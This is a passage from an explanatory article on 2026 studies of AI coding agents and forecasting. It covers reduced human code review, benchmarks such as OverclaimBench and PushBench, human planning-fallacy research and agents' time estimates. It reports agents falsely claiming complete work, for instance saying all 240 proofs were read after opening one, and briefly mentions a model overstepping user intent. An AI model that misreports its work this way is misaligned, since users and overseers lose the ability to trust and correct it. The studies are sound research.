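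The other study, *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026), found no sign that work had to be redone. It examined 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers at a software company whose technology chief had ordered a doubling of output with AI. Monthly pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, while the share that undid an earlier change (reverts) fell slightly. The pull requests also got larger, so developers had not just split the same work into smaller pieces.

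But developers often repair faulty work with a new change instead of reverting it. Pull requests that fixed bugs grew 2.6-fold, compared with 1.8-fold for all pull requests. He and colleagues couldn't tell whether these fixes addressed old faults or new ones in AI-written code. They did find that in the two weeks after an AI-written change was merged, its author was no more likely to open a bug fix in the same project than a new feature. The rapid growth in pull requests also lowers the revert share, because reverts of older changes are counted against a larger number of new ones.

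Meanwhile, people were reviewing less of the code. The share of pull requests that received any human review fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written human comment fell from about 39% to 21%. Automated review grew from about 19% to 84%. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found a similar decline in human review across 224 organizations. By June 2026, human reviewers wrote 64% fewer comments per thousand lines on AI-assisted changes than reviewers had written on changes in early 2024, and 54% fewer on changes without detectable AI use.

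Less human review could mean that faults stay hidden longer, which would partly explain a low revert share. It could also mean that automated reviewers catch the faults before the merge. He and colleagues conclude that quality did not drop suddenly, but they can't rule out slower damage. To measure it, they would need records that link each defect or outage to the change that caused it.

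## What agents report about their own progress

As people review less of the code that agents write, they rely more on the agents' reports of what got done. PushBench, Cai and colleagues' counting benchmark, lets researchers compare these reports with a verifier's count.

### Counting to a hundred

The verifier counts each valid item once, even if the agent submits it several times. An agent makes a false completion if it claims to have finished while this count is below the target, and it stops prematurely if it stops below the target without claiming to have finished. A false completion is also overclaiming if the agent's own record shows the shortfall. It is an honest mistake if, for example, the agent submitted 100 items toward a target of 100 and had no indication that the verifier had rejected 30 of them.

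Cai and colleagues tested three GPT models in two harnesses. In some tasks, the agent searched a software repository for 10 to 100 items of a given kind. In others, it worked through a backlog of small jobs, such as checking a column in a data file, until 3 to 20 of them passed a test. The researchers repeated each task under three rules. The results below combine all models and harnesses.

| Rule | Item searches completed | Backlogs completed |
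|---|---|---|
| The agent may stop at any time | 20% | 0% |
| The harness refuses to end the run below the target | 25% | 0% |
| The harness also tracks verified progress | 73% | 35% |

Blocking false completions helped little because runs seldom ended that way. Including the backlog runs with an extra memory system, agents could stop at any time in 288 runs. They ran out of steps in 137 of these, stopped early without claiming to have finished in 102, succeeded in 41 and ended with a false completion in 8. In the item searches, agents often wasted steps resubmitting items. For the smallest model, duplicates made up almost nine tenths of all submissions.

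Besides keeping count, the tracking rule moves a repeated search to the next page of results and submits candidates the agent has already seen. In one comparison, the success rate was 72% with these automatic submissions and 44% without them, so part of the gain comes from the harness doing some of the agent's work. Cai and colleagues define progress inflation but give no figures for how often it occurred.

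They also tested two commercial coding agents, Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 and Codex with GPT-5.4. Each agent finished seven of nine 50-item searches and three of nine 100-item searches, whether or not it was told to keep a checklist.

Some of the drop is to be expected because the task is longer. If a 100-item search is like two 50-item searches in a row, an agent that completes seven of nine 50-item searches should complete about 60% of the 100-item ones, or five or six out of nine. With so few tasks, completing only three could be bad luck.

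### Files that nobody opened

False claims were much more common in OverclaimBench, a set of file-reviewing tasks. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models five collections to review, ranging from 100 program files to 519 planning documents. The agents had to write a one-page brief and explain how they had scoped the review. Each model attempted each task 20 times, except that Gemini 3.1 Pro refused the three tasks involving code, leaving 1,140 runs.

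A file counts as read if the output of any tool the agent uses includes at least one line that occurs in no other file. A keyword search that returns one such line is enough, and so is a line read by a subagent, a helper that does part of the job for the main agent. Even under this lenient rule, 67.9% of the reviews missed at least one file. Among the runs that touched every file, 17.8% had read less than half of the lines, so more reviews would have counted as incomplete under a stricter rule.

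A judge model then compared each report with the list of files the agent had and hadn't touched. Smyth and colleagues had also planted one to four defects in each collection and checked which ones the reports mentioned.

| What happened | Share of all runs | Share of incomplete reviews | Planted defects missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent touched every file | 32.1% | – | 32.4% |
| It missed files and admitted this | 13.3% | 19.6% | 76.8% |
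| It missed files and did not mention this | 18.7% | 27.5% | 42.0% |
| It missed files and claimed a complete review | 35.9% | 52.8% | 58.2% |

The reviews in the last two rows were misleading, and together they make up 80.4% of the incomplete reviews. The share ranged from 59% for Claude Opus 5 to 96% for GPT-5.6 Luna. In one run, Claude Sonnet 5 opened one of 240 mathematical proofs and reported that it had read all 240 in full. Other reports were misleading without containing a false statement. GPT-5.6 Terra wrote that it had "enumerated and compiled all 221 modules" of a program, which was true, but it had never opened 85 of them. In another run, Opus 5 honestly reported 113 unread proofs as "the main gap in what I'm telling you".

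Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed planted defects about 1.8 times as often as agents that touched every file. Unread lines probably caused the misses, rather than the false claim itself, since agents reported 83.2% of the defects when they had read all the relevant lines and 1.8% when they hadn't. Agents that admitted a gap missed even more defects, partly because many of their runs came from the proof task, where the defects were hard to spot. But readers who know about a gap can have the remaining files checked, which they would have no reason to do if they trusted a false claim of completeness.

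In another experiment with six models, Smyth and colleagues either required or prohibited the use of subagents. Requiring them cut the number of incomplete reviews from 342 to 195 out of 600. But the incomplete reviews were misleading more often, 94% of the time instead of 81%, and the researchers conclude that delegation doesn't make agents more honest. Across all runs, however, the share with misleading reports fell from 46% to 30.5%.

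These rates don't describe agents' work in general. Smyth and colleagues developed the tasks by testing them on Claude Opus, and chose large collections because simpler ones did not reliably produce the behavior. The judge was consistent, giving the same verdict all eight times on 91% of the incomplete reviews, but those verdicts could still be wrong.

### Reports in ordinary use

*Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* draws on real conversations between developers and agents rather than tasks designed to make reporting difficult. The researchers started with cases in which a user had challenged a report and the agent had admitted the fault, then compared each disputed claim with the record of the work. Of the 339 claims they could classify, 235 (69.3%) overstated what the work had achieved.

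Agents made some of these overstatements after doing real work. In 110 claims, the agent reported something as complete when a required part was missing. One agent changed a form so that users could pick a domain from a list, ran a successful build and wrote "All changes are in place", but other controls on the same page still made users type the domain. In 56 claims, the agent treated an intermediate result as proof of a larger one. For example, an agent tested a plugin with a simulated client, found that it started in 19 milliseconds and assured the user that it would no longer hang. The plugin hung when the user tried it immediately afterwards.

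The 69.3% is a share of the faulty claims that users challenged, not of all reports. A broken feature is easier to notice than a wrong explanation of why it broke, so overstated success may be a smaller share of the faults that nobody challenged.

To estimate how common faulty reports are, the researchers drew a separate random sample of 435 reports. They found at least one unfaithful claim in 162 of them (37.2%), and 100 of those reports had more than one. The count includes wrong numbers and unsupported explanations as well as overstated success. A typical report contains several claims, about six on average among those the researchers could assess, so a report can be mostly accurate and still count as unfaithful.

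### Almost finished or barely started

A team with the 90% syndrome has done a lot of work, but its progress report is wrong because some of that work is faulty or missing. The agent that changed the form fits this description fairly well, because it had counted the page's other controls as done, just as Cooper's clients had counted their undiscovered rework as done.

Many false reports are less closely related to how much work the agent has done. In OverclaimBench, agents that had read less than a tenth of the material claimed a complete review about as often as agents that had read nearly all of it. If agents made these false claims because they were almost finished, the claims should be much more common among those that had read nearly everything.

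Chen, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Done, But Not Sure*, measured this more directly with simulated household robots. The tasks included finding objects, moving them and switching on appliances. An agent saw only what was in front of it, received no confirmation that an action had worked, and had to end each task with a report. A program tracked the agent's progress from 0 to 1, using measures such as its distance from the target and whether an object was in the right state.

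The ten main models attempted 1,000 tasks each and together made 2,574 false reports of success. In about four in five of these, the agent had made zero progress, meaning it had moved no closer to the target and had changed nothing that mattered. This share ranged from 65% to 88% across the models. False reports of success were rare or absent when progress was above 0.75.

This is nearly the opposite of "ninety percent done", but it doesn't show that agents judge their progress well near the end. Failed runs may rarely get that far. When the task is to walk to a lamp and switch it on, the last action completes the job, so an agent has little chance to be 90% done and misjudge its progress. The tasks were also short, with limits of 5 to 40 steps. The "false finishes" in *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench* can't show how well agents judge their progress near the end either, because Li and colleagues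 counted only runs that had already scored at least 0.75.

Some of the household agents made the reverse error and went on working after they had finished. InternVL3.5-38B achieved the goal in 399 tasks and failed to report it in 201 of them, usually because it kept moving around until its steps ran out. When models correctly reported success, they did so within about two steps of achieving it.

The errors that researchers have measured are mostly cruder than the 90% syndrome. An agent claims that a job is finished, and the claim is often only loosely related to how much work it has done. Researchers in these studies collected one report at the end of each run and didn't ask agents for a percentage at regular intervals, so a reported figure that climbs to 90% and stays there could have gone undetected.

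### Lost count

An agent may misreport its progress because it has lost track of what it has done. The duplicate submissions in PushBench support this explanation, and so does the large improvement when the harness kept track of the work. But that experiment mainly helps explain why agents fail to finish. It produced only eight false completions in 288 runs, too few to show much about why agents report unfinished work as finished.

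Losing track is also a poor explanation for the most extreme reports in OverclaimBench. Each collection fit within the commercial models' context windows, and an agent that opened only one of 240 proofs is unlikely to have claimed to read them all because it lost count. Smaller gaps, such as 175 files read out of 221, could be counting mistakes. Researchers could test this by giving the agent an accurate list of the files it had opened, just before it wrote its report. If it still claimed to have read everything, a lost count could not be the reason.

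### Weak checking

An agent can also misjudge the results of its work even when it knows what it did. In *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?* (Park and Choi, 2026), an agent repeatedly edited a website's sign-up pages to attract more sign-ups, which a simulator counted. The agent claimed an improvement in all 54 cycles, but 56% of the changes brought no improvement.

In one run, the first three changes raised sign-ups from 33 to 104, and the next three lowered them to 91. The agent's reports described all six as improvements, and the loop accepted the last three as well.

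The 54 claims are weaker evidence of false reporting than they appear. The agent was predicting effects that it could not yet measure, so its record did not contradict the claims. An agent that has to propose an improvement will also rarely submit a change and call it useless. Park and Choi call the experiment a pilot. It used one agent model on one main task, with three runs per condition.

Park and Choi's design separates the quality of a judge from the information available to it. They had a stronger model decide whether to accept each change. It could read the pages and the changes but not the sign-up count, and it still accepted 40% of the harmful changes and rejected 38% of the helpful ones. On a second task, where success meant meeting five requirements that anyone could check on the page, the same judge made no errors. When the agent's own claim determined which changes were accepted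 on this second task, half of the accepted changes achieved nothing. These were mostly polish added after the page had met every requirement, so this failure was fairly harmless.

Missing information can't account for most of the false reports by coding agents, because the evidence was usually in the record of the agents' work. The researchers who collected the reports built a checking program on GPT-6 Astra and gave it each report, the record of the preceding work and a guide to typical faults. It found 87% of the unfaithful claims, and 91% of the claims it flagged were unfaithful. The same model found 60% when simply asked to look for unfaithful claims. These results don't show whether the agents had failed to check or had checked and reported something else.

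In the proof task, Smyth and colleagues asked a model to approve or reject a single faulty proof. When the model approved the proof, its reports restated the faulty step in its correct form without mentioning the change. It also wrote that every step had a justification, although the faulty step was the only one without any. Smyth and colleagues suggest that the model recognized a familiar argument and reproduced it instead of checking the text, but they describe this as an interpretation.

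Chen and colleagues gave their household agents a signal when an object was out of reach or the path was blocked. Gemini 3.1 Pro's completion rate rose by 14 percentage points, and it reported nearly all of the additional successes correctly. Claude Sonnet 4's rate of false reports fell by 23 points, but more of its runs ended with no report, and its rate of correctly reported success rose by less than one point. GPT-5.4's rate of false reports fell by less than 4 points, and it still ended more than half of its tasks with one. Poor information was therefore part of the problem for some models. Chen and colleagues say their design can't distinguish an agent that misjudges the scene from one that reports success by default to end the task.

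### Training that rewards apparent success

People who hold back bad news often fear blame. Training may put comparable pressure on agents, because it makes a model more likely to repeat whatever earned a high score. If the grader relies on the final report, an agent that admits a gap may score lower than one that claims the work is complete.

Smyth and colleagues also consider a case in which no grader is fooled. If the training tasks were so easy that the model always did the work it reported, training would never have penalized a false claim. The model could then have learned to report completion rather than to do the work, and the difference would appear only on long or tedious tasks.

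OverclaimBench can't test either version because it compares finished models whose training differed in many ways. A direct test would train two copies of one model, grading one on only its final report and the other on the whole record. If the first copy made more false claims on the same tasks, the difference in grading would be the likely cause.

The best evidence for the training explanation comes from OpenAI. According to Smyth and colleagues, the company attributed false claims by its earlier model o3 to graders that rewarded attempts that looked successful. It then trained models on impossible tasks and rewarded them for admitting failure. The GPT-5.6 models came out after that change, but 93.6% of their incomplete reviews in OverclaimBench were still misleading. This doesn't refute the explanation, because the new training used impossible tasks, whereas the file reviews were possible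 but long. The models may have learned to admit that they can't do a task without learning to admit that they skipped part of a task they could have finished.

### What developers have published

Developers also test their own models for false claims, and some of their results look much better. According to Digital Applied's *Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5* (2026), Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for these models gives Fable 5 a 4.6% rate of dishonest summaries of coding work, compared with 65.2% for the older Sonnet 4.6.

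Fable 5 did much worse in OverclaimBench, where 40 of its 100 reviews were misleading. The two results are compatible because they concern different kinds of report, a summary of coding work and a claim to have read hundreds of files. But a low rate of misleading reports on the first kind evidently doesn't guarantee a low rate on the second.

OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6 reports that in coding tasks the model was more inclined than GPT-5.5 to go beyond what the user intended. Smyth and colleagues note that the card also lists "overclaiming success" among the misbehaviors seen in coding work. Forkast describes one such case from the card, in which the model edited a research draft to say that an equation had been computed and verified when it had not. A single case doesn't give a rate that can be compared with Anthropic's 4.6%.

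Honesty does not necessarily improve with each new model. Anthropic describes Mythos 5.1 as less honest under pressure than other recent Claude models because it more often complies when a system prompt (the deployer's standing instructions) calls for statements it knows to be false.

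## The planning fallacy in human forecasts

An agent's report describes the work it has supposedly done, but a user deciding whether to let it continue also needs a forecast of the remaining work. Most of what researchers know about such forecasts comes from studies of people.

### The inside view and the outside view

The standard account of the planning fallacy is Kahneman and Tversky's 1979 paper. Kahneman and Tversky (1977), in *Intuitive Prediction*, an earlier version of that paper, separate what a forecaster knows about the case at hand from what the forecaster knows about similar cases. Someone who takes the inside view imagines how this particular task will go and adds up the steps. Someone who takes the outside view asks how long such tasks usually take. (The 1977 version calls these the "internal" and "external" approaches.)

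The inside view tends to produce forecasts that are too short, even when the forecaster judges each step sensibly. A building is finished on time only if the materials arrive, nobody goes on strike and the weather is normal. Suppose ten independent problems could delay it, each with a 7% chance of happening. The chance that none happens is 0.93¹⁰, or 48%, so a delay is more likely than not even though each problem is unlikely. Kahneman and Tversky argue that people don't grasp this intuitively. The safety margins people add are rarely large enough, because people stay too close to their first estimate. The outside view doesn't require a list of possible problems, because the durations of past projects already include the delays that such problems caused.

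Knowing a project in detail can make a forecast worse, because it makes the project seem unique. Kahneman and Tversky therefore suggest changing the question. An expert asked what a new product will cost to develop thinks about its components, but one asked by what percentage it will exceed its budget is more likely to think of other products that went over budget.

### Theses, bicycles and a computer tutorial

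*Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"* (Buehler, Griffin and Ross, 1994) tested this account on university students. In a classroom survey, students said they had finished about two thirds of their earlier projects later than expected, so they knew such forecasts tend to be wrong. Their new forecasts were still too optimistic.

| Task | Average forecast | Average actual time | Finished by the forecast time |
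|---|---|---|---|
| Honors thesis, best estimate | 33.9 days | 55.5 days | 30% |
| Honors thesis, if everything went as badly as possible | 48.6 days | 55.5 days | 49% |
| School projects planned for the coming week | 5.8 days | 10.7 days | 37% |
| Other projects, such as fixing a bicycle | 5.0 days | 9.2 days | 43% |

Fewer than half of the students finished their theses by their own worst-case date. The averages understate the error because they leave out four theses that were still unfinished two semesters later. But the forecasts were informative, since students who predicted a later date generally finished later, with a correlation of 0.77 for the best estimates.

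Buehler and colleagues tested whether the students were being optimistic to impress the researchers. They told some of those forecasting everyday projects that the study would test the accuracy of their predictions, and these students' forecasts were just as optimistic. On average, the students were at least 70% sure of meeting their forecasts.

In another study, students thought aloud while making a forecast. On average, 71% of their remarks were about their plans, 3% were about problems that might come up and 1% were about past problems. Kahneman and Tversky's account predicts this, although students may have considered things they didn't mention. For example, they rarely mentioned their deadlines, but their forecasts followed the deadlines closely.

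Buehler and colleagues then tried to make students take the outside view. Each student had one or two weeks to complete a computer tutorial that took about an hour, and the computer recorded when they finished. One group only made a forecast. A second group first recalled when they usually finished such assignments. A third group also worked out when they would finish the tutorial if they followed their usual pattern, and described how that could happen.

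| Group | Average forecast | Average actual time | Average size of error | Finished by the forecast time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast only | 5.5 days | 6.8 days | 1.8 days | 29% |
| Recalled past assignments | 5.3 days | 6.3 days | 2.0 days | 38% |
| Connected them to the tutorial | 7.0 days | 7.0 days | 1.9 days | 60% |

Remembering the past made little difference to students' forecasts unless they also connected it to the new task. Even then, individual forecasts were no more accurate. Some students had become too pessimistic, and their errors canceled out the optimism of others in the average.

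Students who forecast when someone else would finish were too pessimistic on average. They predicted that the first group would take 8.5 days. That group had predicted 5.5 days for itself and took 6.8. Nearly half of the observers mentioned the other person's past record, compared with 2% of the people doing the task.

All these studies measured when people finished, not how long they worked. A student who completed a one-hour tutorial after seven days had spent nearly all of that time on other things. The errors therefore include delays from procrastination and competing commitments, which may not apply to an agent that works without interruption.

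### Reference class forecasting

Reference class forecasting turns the outside view into a calculation. *From Nobel Prize to Project Management* (2013) describes three steps: choose a class of similar past projects, find the distribution of their outcomes, and compare the new project with that distribution.

Suppose a developer estimates that a job will take ten days and has records of ten similar jobs. Dividing the actual time of each by its original estimate gives 0.9, 1.0, 1.0, 1.1, 1.2, 1.3, 1.5, 1.8, 2.2 and 4.0. The median is 1.25, so 12.5 days should be enough about half the time. Eight of the ten jobs took no more than 1.8 times their estimate, so 18 days should be enough about 80% of the time. The mean is 1.6, which gives 16 days. This is the best figure for planning a whole year of such jobs, because it allows for the occasional one that takes four times as long as estimated.

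Planners use the same method for large public works. *Survival of the Unfittest* (2013) gives the example of a railway with a conventional cost estimate of £4 billion. Based on past rail projects, planners would add £1.6 billion if investors accept a 50% risk of an overrun, and £2.7 billion if they accept only a 10% risk.

Kahneman and Tversky's own procedure also uses the forecaster's impression of the particular case:

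corrected forecast = class average + r × (first estimate − class average)

Here r is the correlation between past forecasts and outcomes. The best forecast ranges from the class average when r is 0, meaning the forecaster's impressions have had no predictive value, to the forecaster's first estimate when r is 1. In their example, a publisher expects a book to sell 12,000 copies, similar books sell 4,000 on average, and r is about 0.6, so the corrected forecast is 8,800.

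According to *The Oxford Olympics Study 2016* (2016), planners in countries including the UK, Denmark and Switzerland have used reference class forecasting, and Kahneman called it "the single most important piece of advice" for making forecasts more accurate. Neither its use nor his endorsement shows how well it works. Kahneman and Tversky wrote in 1977 that nobody had systematically evaluated their procedure, and in the tutorial experiment a similar exercise removed the bias without making the errors smaller. *Delusion and Deception in Large Infrastructure Projects* (2013) says that collecting valid data on past projects is the hardest and slowest part of the method.

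### A few enormous overruns

Results from a large sample of information technology projects are more complicated than those of the student studies. *The Empirical Reality of IT Project Cost Overruns* (Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues, 2022) covers 5,392 projects completed between 2002 and 2014, with both estimated and actual costs for 4,677 of them. The median project cost exactly what its planners had estimated, and overruns were about as common as underruns. But the average project cost 1.8 times its estimate, because a few overruns were enormous. In the most extreme case, a job budgeted at $1,500 cost $425,000.

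The costs of 495 projects were more than double the estimate. Flyvbjerg and colleagues found that these projects follow a power law, in which extreme values are far more common than in a bell curve. If x is the final cost divided by the estimate, their fitted curve implies that

share of these projects that exceed x = (x/2)^−1.3

About 41% of the projects that reach twice their estimated cost therefore go on to reach four times the estimate, and 41% of those go on to reach eight times. A project that has spent double its budget has an even chance of ending above 3.4 times the budget, so a large overrun is no sign that a project is nearly finished. Overruns beyond ten times the estimate are even worse in the real data than on the curve.

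Flyvbjerg and colleagues suggest that the extreme cases arise when a fault in one component spreads to others that depend on it. They simulated projects with 300 components, two of which were connected to many others, and also got a power law. However, they allowed the first faulty component to exceed its planned cost of one unit by up to 280 units, so the simulation shows only that such a process could produce a long tail.

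The sample probably makes IT projects look better than they are, because it leaves out canceled projects and only 29 of the 367 companies that the researchers contacted supplied data. Even so, the median gives reason to doubt that average overruns prove the planning fallacy, since the estimates were typically meant to be the most likely cost. A planner can estimate the typical project correctly and still go far over budget in total if a few projects have very large overruns.

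### Other explanations for overruns

Kahneman and Tversky assume that people neglect what they know about the past. Roy, Christenfeld and McKenzie argued in a 2005 review that people do base forecasts on how long they remember past tasks taking, but remember them as shorter than they were. If so, accurate records should correct the forecasts. The tutorial experiment gives this explanation little support. The students' forecasts were unrelated to when they said they usually finished. They also remembered usually finishing about one day before a deadline, but finished the tutorial about four days before it, so forecasts based on their memories would have been too pessimistic. However, the students were recalling finishing dates, and people may well underestimate the hours they worked.

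In a 2012 review, *From Origami to Software Development*, Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen found that people often overestimate how long short tasks will take and underestimate long ones. Part of this pattern can arise without any bias. Suppose a person forecasts 60 minutes for every task, and half of the tasks take 30 minutes and half take 90. The forecasts are right on average, but sorting the tasks by actual length will show that the person overestimated all the short ones and underestimated all the long ones.

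Forecasters can also give a low figure on purpose. This makes sense if they know the likely cost, a lower figure helps win approval, and they will face little penalty for the overrun. *Delusion and Deception in Large Infrastructure Projects* calls this strategic misrepresentation and distinguishes it from honest optimism. The explanation is plausible for public works and competitive bids, but less so for everyday tasks such as fixing a bicycle, where a student gains little by lying about the finish date. Kahneman and Tversky note that the planning fallacy often occurs even when underestimates are penalized. Better forecasting methods won't stop a planner who wants a low number, since the planner can choose a flattering set of past projects for comparison.

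A client can end up with a low estimate even if every bidder is honest and unbiased. Suppose a job will cost $100,000 whoever does it, and five contractors make independent estimates that are right on average but typically off by $20,000 (one standard deviation of a bell curve). The lowest of the five will be about $77,000 on average, so a client who always accepts the lowest bid will see typical overruns of about 30%. Detecting this effect would require examining the losing bids too. The effect can't explain the student studies, which included every forecast.

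Finally, the task may grow after the forecast. NASA's DE-A satellite software, for example, grew by about half, and the effort doubled from 1,100 to 2,200 person-days. At the originally planned effort per instruction, the larger program would have taken about 1,680 person-days, so the growth in size accounts for roughly half of the overrun.

Whether that half counts as a forecasting error depends on why the program grew. Abdel-Hamid describes tasks that were missed at the start and discovered during the work. If NASA had instead asked for new features, the original forecast could have been right for the original job. Software planners tend to think of a program's main functions and forget less visible parts such as error handling, so the inside view can cause what looks like growth in the task.

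### Estimates that change the project

Abdel-Hamid argues that the usual way to judge a forecast, comparing it with what happened, can be misleading because the forecast affects how managers run the project. A tight schedule, for example, may lead them to hire more people, who then need training. A generous one leaves time for unnecessary features and long coffee breaks, in line with Parkinson's law that work expands to fill the time available.

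Abdel-Hamid demonstrated this by rerunning the simulated DE-A project with estimates from COCOMO, a real estimation model, and from WHIZ, an invented tool.

| | WHIZ | COCOMO |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated effort | 3,500 person-days | 1,305 person-days |
| Error against the real project (2,200 person-days) | 59% | 41% |
| Effort when managers start from this estimate | 3,516 person-days | 2,588 person-days |
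| Error against the rerun project | 0.5% | 50% |

WHIZ looks less accurate than COCOMO when compared with the real project, but it looks almost perfect when managers use it, only because the project then uses up the excessive budget. A company that judged its estimation tools by accuracy alone would choose WHIZ and spend 36% more than with COCOMO.

This also makes reference class forecasting harder, because records of past projects include waste caused by earlier bad estimates. In another set of simulations, Abdel-Hamid assumed that managers knew the program's true size from the start. The project took the least effort when the initial estimate was about 1,900 person-days. Lower estimates increased the effort because managers hired too few people early and had to add more later. Using the historical figure of 2,200 person-days would have wasted 234 of them.

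These results come from a model, and forecasts don't always change behavior. In the tutorial experiment, the group that connected past assignments to the tutorial predicted later finish times than the other two groups but did not finish significantly later. The deadline had a much larger effect. Students with one week finished after 4.3 days on average, and those with two weeks after 9.1. An estimate may change how people work mainly when a manager turns it into a budget or a deadline. That pressure could also help explain why the median IT project cost exactly what its planners had estimated.

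### Developers who thought AI had sped them up

METR found a related error among people working with AI. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025), 16 developers completed 246 real tasks in software projects they had worked on for an average of five years. Before each task, the developer forecast how long it would take with and without AI. The researchers then randomly decided whether the developer could use AI tools, mostly the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

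| | Change in working time with AI |
|---|---|
| Developers' forecast beforehand | −24% |
| Developers' estimate afterwards | −20% |
| Forecast by machine learning experts | −38% |
| Forecast by economists | −39% |
| Measured result | +19% |

The 95% confidence interval for the slowdown ran from 2% to 39%, so its size is uncertain, but the developers' belief in a substantial speed-up was wrong across that whole range. METR (2025) considered "people are bad at estimating speedup from AI" a more robust conclusion than the slowdown itself. The developers knew their projects unusually well, which left less for AI to contribute, and they accepted fewer than 44% of its code suggestions.

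The developers could still tell long tasks from short ones. Their forecasts correlated with the actual times at 0.64 when they could use AI and 0.59 when they couldn't. A correlation doesn't measure whether the forecasts were too short overall, since it would be the same if every task took twice as long as predicted.

Developers can misjudge the speed-up from AI without underestimating the task, and vice versa, because a speed-up compares two durations. Suppose a developer forecasts 60 minutes without AI and 45 minutes with it, a saving of 25%. If the true times are 120 and 90 minutes, both forecasts are much too short, as in the planning fallacy, but the predicted saving is exactly right. If the true times are 38 minutes without AI and 45 with it, the forecast for working with AI is exactly right, but the task takes 18% longer with AI.

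The developers also had no clear record to consult, because each did a given task only once, with or without AI, and never saw how long it would have taken the other way. People who commit the planning fallacy, by contrast, know that similar tasks ran late but ignore it. The developers' belief persisted even after the work was over, when there was nothing left to forecast. The two errors are related because in both cases people trust a plausible story about the work over measured times.

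The slowdown found in the first trial is out of date. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) describes a second trial that began in August 2025 with newer tools. Ten developers from the first trial took an estimated 18% less time with AI, with a confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more. For 47 new developers, the estimate was 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more.

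METR considers these figures unreliable and probably too low. Some developers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI, and 30% to 50% of the participants said they held back some tasks for the same reason. One avoided submitting tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without. Some developers also worked on other things while their agents were running, which made it hard to tell how long a task took.

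People now estimate a much larger benefit. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers early in the year, and the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. The median estimates of how much more valuable their work had become were lower, between 1.4 and 2 times. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of added value of any group, perhaps because they knew about the first trial. The survey didn't measure how long work took, so it can't show whether people have become better at judging the effect.

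A newer experiment gave everyone the same task, so it doesn't rely on such judgments. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours to make a program for training a model run faster. Those who used Claude Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what users of the older Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up. But the pilot compares two AI models, so it doesn't show how much faster either group was than people working without AI.

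## How agents forecast their own time, cost and success

People tend to underestimate how long their own work will take, but in the 2026 experiments, agents mostly overestimated it. They also mostly underestimated how many tokens they would use and overestimated their chance of success.

### Fifteen minutes

*AgentTime* (Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, 2026) tested time forecasts on 222 tasks from 18 benchmarks, ranging from exam questions to desktop work and research projects. Each agent estimated how many minutes it would take to complete a task. In a separate session, the same agent did the task with no time limit while an outside timer measured how long it took.

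| | Fable 5.1 | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median forecast | 15 minutes | 15 minutes | 15 minutes |
| Median actual runtime | 13 minutes | 10 minutes | 6 minutes |
| Forecasts that were too high | 63% | 66% | 83% |
| Forecast divided by runtime, on average | 1.3 | 1.4 | About 3 |
| Typical miss in either direction | 2.6-fold | 2.9-fold | 3.8-fold |

The last two rows are geometric means. A forecast of half the runtime and one of twice the runtime cancel out in the first, but both count as twofold errors in the second. The two rows together show that Fable and Astra made large errors in both directions that mostly cancelled out, while Sol's forecasts were consistently too long.

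The forecasts rose with the length of the task, even though the shared median of 15 minutes looks like a stock answer. When a task took ten times as long, forecasts were typically about eight times as long for Fable and Sol and 13 times as long for Astra. Older models did much worse in a preliminary study that had them rebuild existing programs from scratch. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 both predicted roughly an hour and a half for almost everything. Opus took 85 minutes on average, so it seemed well calibrated. GPT-5.5 took 17.5 minutes, so its similar forecasts were about four times too long.

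*Can LLMs Perceive Time?* (Garikaparthi, 2026), an earlier study, found larger errors on shorter tasks. It gave models 68 tasks that commercial models finish in 1 to 90 seconds, such as writing a haiku or fixing a small bug. GPT-5's forecasts averaged 7.0 times the actual duration and GPT-4o's averaged 4.4 times.

Two small open models did not fit this pattern. OLMo3-7B's median forecast was about half the actual duration. It overestimated the time for easy tasks by a factor of 1.8 but predicted only 0.39 times the actual duration for the hardest ones. Its forecasts did not correlate with the actual durations, so they probably contained no useful information about them. The model ran on local hardware, which may have slowed the hard tasks.

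### Human durations as an anchor

Garikaparthi argues that models have learned from text how long tasks take people but have no information about their own speed. That speed depends on the hardware, the network and the provider's settings, none of which appear in the prompt. As a result, models forecast minutes for tasks that take them seconds.

One experiment varied how much GPT-5 reasoned before answering. Its median forecast was 7.8 times too long at the lowest setting and 3.8 times too long at the highest. Garikaparthi attributes the improvement to longer runs, which happened to bring the actual times closer to human ones.

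GPT-5 also seems to judge duration by how hard a task looks. In 11 pairs where the task labeled harder was faster, it picked the slower task only twice. Several pairs were nearly tied, such as one with times of 12.6 and 13.1 seconds, which weakens this evidence.

Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol evidently don't just repeat human durations when they estimate their own time. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko varied whose time the question asked about in 4,100 fresh sessions with the two agents. Fable's estimates for a skilled human were about four times as long as those for itself, and Sol's were about three times as long. By comparison, replacing "complete" with "finish" changed the estimates by only about 10%.

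The agents may still start from a human duration and adjust it too little, a bias psychologists call anchoring. On short tasks, neither agent expected to be faster than a person, although agents often are. On long tasks, they expected to be about ten times faster. In one extreme case, Fable predicted that rebuilding LuaJIT, a tool for running Lua programs, would take it 8 hours and a person 4,000 hours. These results fit anchoring but don't establish it, since an agent could estimate the two durations separately. A direct test would be to give an agent different invented human times for the same task and check whether its forecast for itself changed with them.

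### Is this the planning fallacy in reverse?

Ofengenden and Andriushchenko describe the agents' errors as the opposite of the human planning fallacy. The errors are in the opposite direction from those in the student studies, but the comparison has several problems.

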